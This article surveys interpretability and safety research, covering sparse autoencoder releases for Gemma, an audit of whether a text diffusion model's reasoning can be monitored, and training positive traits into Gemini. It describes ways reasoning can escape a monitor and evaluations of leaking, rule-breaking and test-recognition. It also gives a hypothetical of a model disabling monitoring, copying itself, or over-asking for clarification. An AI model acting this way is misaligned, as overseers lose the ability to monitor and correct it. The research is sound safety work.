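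An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. SAEs can show which latents are active before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one set into the other. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output through a layer of sparse latents. If the model's attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers are linear, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier latent contributed to a later one.

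Part of what an MLP does may itself be linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to use latents to imitate that part. A skip transcoder handles it separately with a learned matrix $W_{skip}$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The latents can then represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved reconstruction in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

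A model may spread one concept over several layers, and SAEs trained on each layer separately would capture only part of it. Crosscoders address this by using one set of latents for several layers. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders are "weakly causal", meaning that each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the activations of that layer and later ones, so it can't use later information to explain earlier activations. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used in its tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, apply the same idea to MLPs.

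These multi-layer models take a lot of compute to train because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. To save training time, McDougall and colleagues started them from the weights of trained single-layer models. Joining those models together produced many duplicates, since SAEs on different layers often learn nearly the same latent. The team therefore chose latents layer by layer, starting with the earliest, and excluded the most similar ones in later layers after each choice. They also began with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they examined, the latents' directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that single-layer latents are a good first approximation.

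For the chat models, the team finetuned the pretrained models' SAEs on conversations in which Gemma 3 wrote the replies. This followed the comparison of chat data that McDougall worked on for the 2025 update.

### Two penalties and the removal of dense latents

The training loss for Gemma Scope 2 includes a quadratic L0 penalty and a frequency penalty. The quadratic L0 penalty controls how many latents are active on a token. For a target of $L^*$ active latents, it is

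$$\lambda \, \frac{2}{L^*} \left(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L^*\right)^2$$

With a target of 50, a token with 60 active latents adds 4λ to the loss, and so does a token with 40. This lets researchers set the L0 they want directly, but the penalty does not depend on which latents are active. The same few could fire on half of all tokens without increasing the penalty, as long as the number of active latents per token stayed on target.

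The frequency penalty deals with high-frequency latents. The 2025 experiment used it in place of the L0 penalty, but McDougall and colleagues used it as a secondary term. In the residual-stream SAEs, an aggressive setting eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The penalty clearly works, but the evaluations don't show whether it makes the SAEs better. McDougall and colleagues don't compare them with otherwise identical SAEs trained without it. They also don't discuss the evidence from Sun and colleagues, although Rajamanoharan is an author of both papers. If a model tracks each token's position in its sentence, that information remains in the activations even when the SAE has no dense latent for it. Either several rarer latents now represent it together, or the SAE fails to reconstruct it.

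Their other evaluations mostly concern reconstruction and interpretability. In SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, latents that activated less often were slightly easier to explain. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 targets improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability scores. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing the same to an MLP or attention output, even though the SAEs missed a similar share of the variance in each case.

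They also compared transcoders for tracing a prediction. On the unfinished acronym "The National Data Authority (N", cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the model's answer. None of these evaluations compared the new SAEs with linear probes on a practical task.

### Why the team released more SAEs

The team released Gemma Scope 2 after deprioritising SAE research earlier that year, but it still planned to use SAEs. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were now less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in tracing large circuits and debugging real models. They had seen a surge of such work, and good open-source research that used the first Gemma Scope. A release by a large lab also spares other researchers the cost of training a full set of SAEs.

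Their list of open problems included jailbreaks, hallucinations and the effects of finetuning. They also invited researchers to look for practical tasks on which SAEs could compete with simple baselines, which SAEs had failed to do when detecting harmful intent.

### Uses in 2026

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used the release to study what finetuning changes. After Gemma 3 1B was finetuned on a reasoning dataset, its layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the original model, where 1 means the same direction. The outputs of the SAE's latents had a similarity of only 0.557. The SAE made a small change much easier to see, but may also have exaggerated it. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 1.6, a rise in its raw score from 1.5 to 1.7 changes its output from 0 to 1.7.

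In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), researchers used the transcoders to repeat an analysis on Gemma 3 that they had developed on Qwen 3, a family of Chinese open models. They looked for latents involved in managing, writing and reading an AI agent's memory. Only the latents for managing memory had a clear causal effect in the 1B model, but those for writing and reading did too in the 4B model. The abilities had appeared in the same order in Qwen 3.

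Other researchers have used Gemma Scope 2 to test SAEs themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether automatic labels for latents still hold when a text's language, script or wording changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the instability of whole sets of latents in all five sizes of Gemma 3. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines whether latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions also influence its answers.

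### Interpretability and usefulness

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test, which does not weight latents by frequency, so their results don't directly assess McDougall's weighted score.

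They measured usefulness by steering. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model wrote, and a language model judged whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's coefficient of about 0.30. This means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The link was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token (a coefficient of 0.54) and disappeared at 520 or more, far above the targets in Gemma Scope 2.

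Many latents steer poorly even when their meaning is clear, so Wang and colleagues selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected SAE latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

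## Two studies from 2026: a text diffusion model and trained character traits

In June 2026 McDougall and his colleagues published two studies that do not use SAEs. In one, they examined whether people can still follow the reasoning of a text diffusion model, an unusual kind of language model. In the other, they tried to train good character traits into a model. Both studies fit the team's pragmatic approach, since each starts from a safety problem and mostly uses simple methods. They appear to be his latest published research as of early December 2026.

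### How DiffusionGemma writes

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, from left to right, and can't change a token once they have written it. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another model check this text for signs of misuse or misbehaviour.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked how well this would work on a text diffusion model. Joshua Engels led the project. McDougall built the software for viewing the model's intermediate guesses, and he ran and wrote up the final versions of all the case studies. Bilal Chughtai, the third primary contributor, ran the experiments on serial depth and monitorability.

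DiffusionGemma is an open model that O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, introduced as up to four times faster than typical autoregressive models. It works on a "canvas" of 256 tokens at once. The canvas starts out as random tokens, and the model revises it in up to 48 denoising steps. In each step, the model:

1. reads the prompt and the whole canvas, and computes a probability for every possible token at every position;
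2. draws a candidate token for each position from these probabilities;
3. keeps the candidates at the positions where it is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else;
4. passes the canvas to the next step, along with one vector for each position.

A token kept in one step can still change in the next. The process stops early once the predictions have high confidence and no longer change. For a longer text, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

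According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model needs about 12 steps per canvas on average and writes around 1,500 tokens per second on a single high-end chip. This speed comes with some loss of quality compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model that Google DeepMind finetuned to create it.

The vectors are what could make the model hard to monitor. Each one is an average of the model's token embeddings (the vectors it uses to represent tokens as input), weighted by the probabilities from the step just completed:

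$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e(v)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $e(v)$ is the token's embedding. Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.3 and "12" 0.1. The canvas can hold only one of these at that position, but the vector contains a mixture of all three. The model could therefore compare several options over many steps without this showing in its final text.

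### Opaque serial depth

Engels and his co-authors divided transparency into two parts. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's state partway through its computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

To see how much depends on the first part, they used opaque serial depth, a measure that Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah proposed earlier in 2026. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that passes through no state people can read. An autoregressive model has a fairly short chain because it produces a readable token after every pass, so any longer reasoning has to go through the text.

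| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6 |

The depth in the last row is for all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, so Engels and colleagues estimate that its usual depth is about a third as large, which would still be nine or ten times that of Gemma 4.

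The absolute numbers are rough. They come from an automatic tool that gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a depth of only 13,750. The 26B model's figure is higher, probably because the model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the tool counts a sorting operation used only to make this efficient. DiffusionGemma has the same design as the 26B model, so comparing those two is more meaningful.

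### Can people read the vectors?

Anyone can read the canvas tokens, so the choice between the ratios of 28.6 and 1.1 depends on whether the vectors are readable too. Nanda's idea was to remove most of the information from the vectors and check whether the model got worse. At every position and step, the researchers kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and built the vector from the result. In the example above, keeping the top two tokens would preserve "9" and "8" but lose "12".

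They tested the altered model on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. It matched the original when they kept either the 8 most likely tokens or every token with a probability above 0.03, which is at most 33 tokens per position and usually far fewer. So on average, the model does not need anything else in the vectors to do these tasks.

Even a short list of tokens could carry coded information, so the researchers also checked what the tokens were. They ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared the likely tokens at each step with the final text. A token counted as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token within 10 positions of its own. With the 0.03 cut-off, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first steps. Most of what passes between steps therefore seems to be guesses about the final text.

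Keeping the top 8 tokens gave a less reassuring result. Late in the process, the model is often nearly certain of one token, so the other seven are unlikely and fairly arbitrary. They may be noise, but the researchers could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 0.03 cut-off gives better evidence that the model does not depend on them, because it removes most of them without hurting performance.

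Engels and colleagues call their argument "not airtight". Even ordinary written reasoning can be misleading, and a vector translated into tokens is more likely to be wrongly labelled harmless.

### The monitorability comparison

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Chughtai compared the two models on a public set of tests by Guan and colleagues. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, see whether it changes the model's answers, and check whether a monitor can tell this from the model's reasoning. In others, every correct solution must use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to find evidence of one.

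The two models were similarly monitorable. This result somewhat favors DiffusionGemma, because its chains of thought were shorter, and Guan and colleagues had found that longer ones are generally easier to monitor. But the comparison covers only half of the 12 datasets. It leaves out five because at least one model responded too little to the change in its input, and a sixth, which tests whether a model lies about having completed a task, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

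The tests are also limited in a more basic way, because the model's answers ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an autoregressive model writes its tokens. The unusual reasoning happens inside a single canvas, where it could be much harder to monitor. Future models may have canvases large enough to hold a whole chain of complex reasoning.

### McDougall's case studies

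The case studies concern algorithmic transparency. In one of the simplest, McDougall found that the model predicts how long its answer will be before it has settled what to write. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it was almost certain after one step that every position beyond 55 would be padding, the filler that follows the end of a text. The final answer had 50 tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$, the expected length is

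$$E[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

This estimate was close to the true length after the first step and almost perfect two steps later, across requests for different numbers of sentences.

McDougall also found cases in which the model corrects an answer after working out the reasoning that follows it on the page. One prompt asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer first and explain afterwards. An autoregressive model would have to commit to a number before writing any of its reasoning. DiffusionGemma's predictions changed as follows:

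| Step | Prediction for the answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | About equally split between one-digit and two-digit numbers, with 12 the likeliest two-digit one |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence, after the model has filled in the square roots of the endpoints |

The researchers count 9 as a mistake, but it is wrong only if 400 is excluded. There are eight squares from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784, and 20² = 400 would be the ninth. Either way, the answer changed after text to its right had formed.

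At step 3 the model was also holding two versions of the sentence, because a two-digit answer pushes every later token one place to the right. McDougall called this sequence smearing. The versions differed mainly in spacing, and the researchers found no convincing case of the model holding two sequences with quite different meanings. In principle, a model could use smearing to explore several lines of thought at once.

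The model sometimes fails to correct itself and gets stuck on an early answer, especially if a new answer would shift the rest of the text.

Engels and others discovered another case, which is harder for a monitor. The model had to continue a number sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and replaced it with "Gold" only once those had settled. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but didn't appear in the output, so a monitor that reads only finished text would miss it.

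The order in which tokens settle gives some clues to how the model works. In coding tasks, McDougall often saw the model write the outline and main logic first, then fill in variables and comments that come earlier in the program. In an independent study of this order, *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found only a partial tendency to work from left to right, with order hardly mattering for structured data.

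In their summary, Engels and colleagues conclude that they now understand some of the model's styles of reasoning, but that it remains less algorithmically transparent than an autoregressive model. They don't consider DiffusionGemma itself a concern. Their larger aim was to set a precedent for developers to run similar audits on any new design that does more of its reasoning outside text. Their reassuring results may not carry over to such designs, because DiffusionGemma began as an autoregressive model and its vectors are built from token embeddings, which makes them unusually easy to translate.

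### A later test of the vectors

In the original audit, performance dropped when the researchers kept too few tokens in the vectors. A follow-up study found that the model was often getting stuck repeating a single token. With twice as many steps and a more cautious rule for accepting tokens, it performed well even when the vector contained only the likeliest token. So the earlier drop was largely a side effect of how the model sampled its text.

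In the follow-up, the researchers also looked for tasks in which the model does calculate with less likely tokens, and found a few. In one, the model had to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and J. The researchers added some probability to H in the first position but kept G the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H, so the model had evidently used an option that was not its first choice. The effect also appeared when they added probability to several letters at once, but not when the task was multiplication instead of a shift.

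These vectors were still readable as mixtures of letters, which supports the audit's conclusion about variable transparency. But the study also found that on easy problems, the model tended to settle on its answer before writing the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it, and replacing parts of that reasoning with random tokens made little difference to the answer. On harder problems, the model usually settled on its answer after the reasoning. A monitor may therefore learn little from the written reasoning on easy problems, even when that reasoning is clear.

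### Training Gemini 3 Flash to hold positive traits

The other June study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried to give Gemini 3 Flash principles that would guide its behaviour even in situations very unlike its training. It is the fifth in the team's series of informal updates. McDougall posted it and is the first of its three authors, but it does not specify what each author contributed. The method closely follows work by Li and colleagues, who found that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour, before any chat training, can shape how it generalises.

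The starting point was a traits document, a short list of qualities the team wanted the model to have. From this, the team made two kinds of training data:

- **Midtraining documents** imitate ordinary text, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, and describe a world in which Gemini has the traits. The model trains on them after its general pretraining but before it learns to chat.
- **Synthetic chats** pair a user's message with a reply that shows a trait. The model trains on them by supervised finetuning, which means learning to imitate the replies.

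To make each chat, the team gave one trait to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had it invent a situation where the trait would matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro then critiqued the scenario's realism, wrote a reply with the trait in its instructions, and refined that reply in a separate conversation. A final stage removed poor replies and near-duplicate prompts. The team deleted the instructions before training so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to behave this way without being told to.

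### Results outside the training data

The training chats had one user message each and mostly concerned difficult personal advice. The team therefore chose four evaluations that were OOD in different ways:

| Evaluation | What it tests | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|
| AI delusion validation | Whether the model, acting as a therapist, endorses the delusions of a client played by another model | A long conversation with growing pressure |
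| ODCV | Whether it breaks rules to reach a goal when it has strong incentives to perform | Use of software tools |
| Agentic Misalignment | Whether it does things like leak information when its goals or autonomy are under threat | Use of tools such as email, over several turns |
| Audit Agents | Whether an auditor model can get it to violate a particular trait in five turns | An opponent that adapts its approach |

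Finetuning on the synthetic chats improved the results on all four, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the gains from finetuning. General ability and coding scores stayed mostly flat. The team also tried training on pairs of better and worse replies, but this was harder to tune and only sometimes slightly better.

The Audit Agents result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the others because the team used that evaluation to improve its method. The synthetic chats also contained no tool use, so training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This made the tool-based tests harder to interpret, because a model that can't send an email can't leak information that way, and it may invent an excuse that looks like a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary chat data reduced this problem.

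### Patterns in the synthetic chats

In an early attempt to teach "appropriate agency", the team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" If nearly every example in a dataset calls for a behaviour, a model can do well in training by always producing it, without learning when it is appropriate.

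No single example reveals such a problem, so the team built a tool that analyzes many together. A language model scans batches of chats for recurring patterns, the tool merges patterns found in more than one scan, and a language model then counts how often each occurs in a larger sample.

The team used it to investigate a worse score on the delusion test. Many of the synthetic replies opened by validating the user's emotions, which seemed likely to lead the model to accept false beliefs. To test this, the team removed the chats with these openings and retrained the model. In a separate run, the team removed replies that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user.

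| Pattern removed | How often the model used it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement or disagreement in the first sentence | 52% | 41% |
| Emotional validation in the first sentence | 26% | 20% |

Neither change made much difference to the delusion score, so the suspected cause was probably wrong, at least in this setup. All three models trained on synthetic chats did much better on it than a model trained without them. The experiment also shows that filtering can have a limited effect, since each pattern became only a little over a fifth less common. In its previous update, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the team had already found that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from finetuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

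### Stating a trait and acting on it

The team also tested whether the models could describe the traits. They asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each point in the answer by how well it matched the traits document. Midtraining taught models to describe the traits much more effectively than finetuning on chats alone. The first midtrained models could state the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

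The team also spent many weeks of full-time work on midtraining without a positive result, and often saw severe losses of ability. It suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped, because midtraining a model that can already chat may erase some of what it has learned. Better documents also seemed to help. The successful ones specified which trait an example should show, what Gemini does because of it and why that action reflects the trait. Early documents had too many stories in which someone criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises it was right. The most successful traits document also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them. The team did not test most of these changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered.

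A commenter on Google DeepMind's post worried that this kind of training might teach a model only what to say. A model that develops a drive that conflicts with human control might keep producing text about how kind and aligned it is while disabling its monitoring or copying itself to other computers.

The early midtrained models had a milder version of this gap, since they described values they did not act on. The later results count against the simplest form of the objection. ODCV and Agentic Misalignment score what a model does with its tools, so a model that had learned only to talk about good values should not have improved on them, unless it had become worse at using tools. But both evaluations use staged situations, and a model might behave well because it recognises a test. The team added realism checks to the Audit Agents evaluation to reduce this risk.

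The commenter proposed a more demanding experiment that would train a model on the positive stories while also using large amounts of reinforcement learning to make it pursue goals. The traits would then compete directly with another source of motivation. The team's pipeline ended with finetuning on chats, so its results don't show whether the traits would survive that reinforcement learning.
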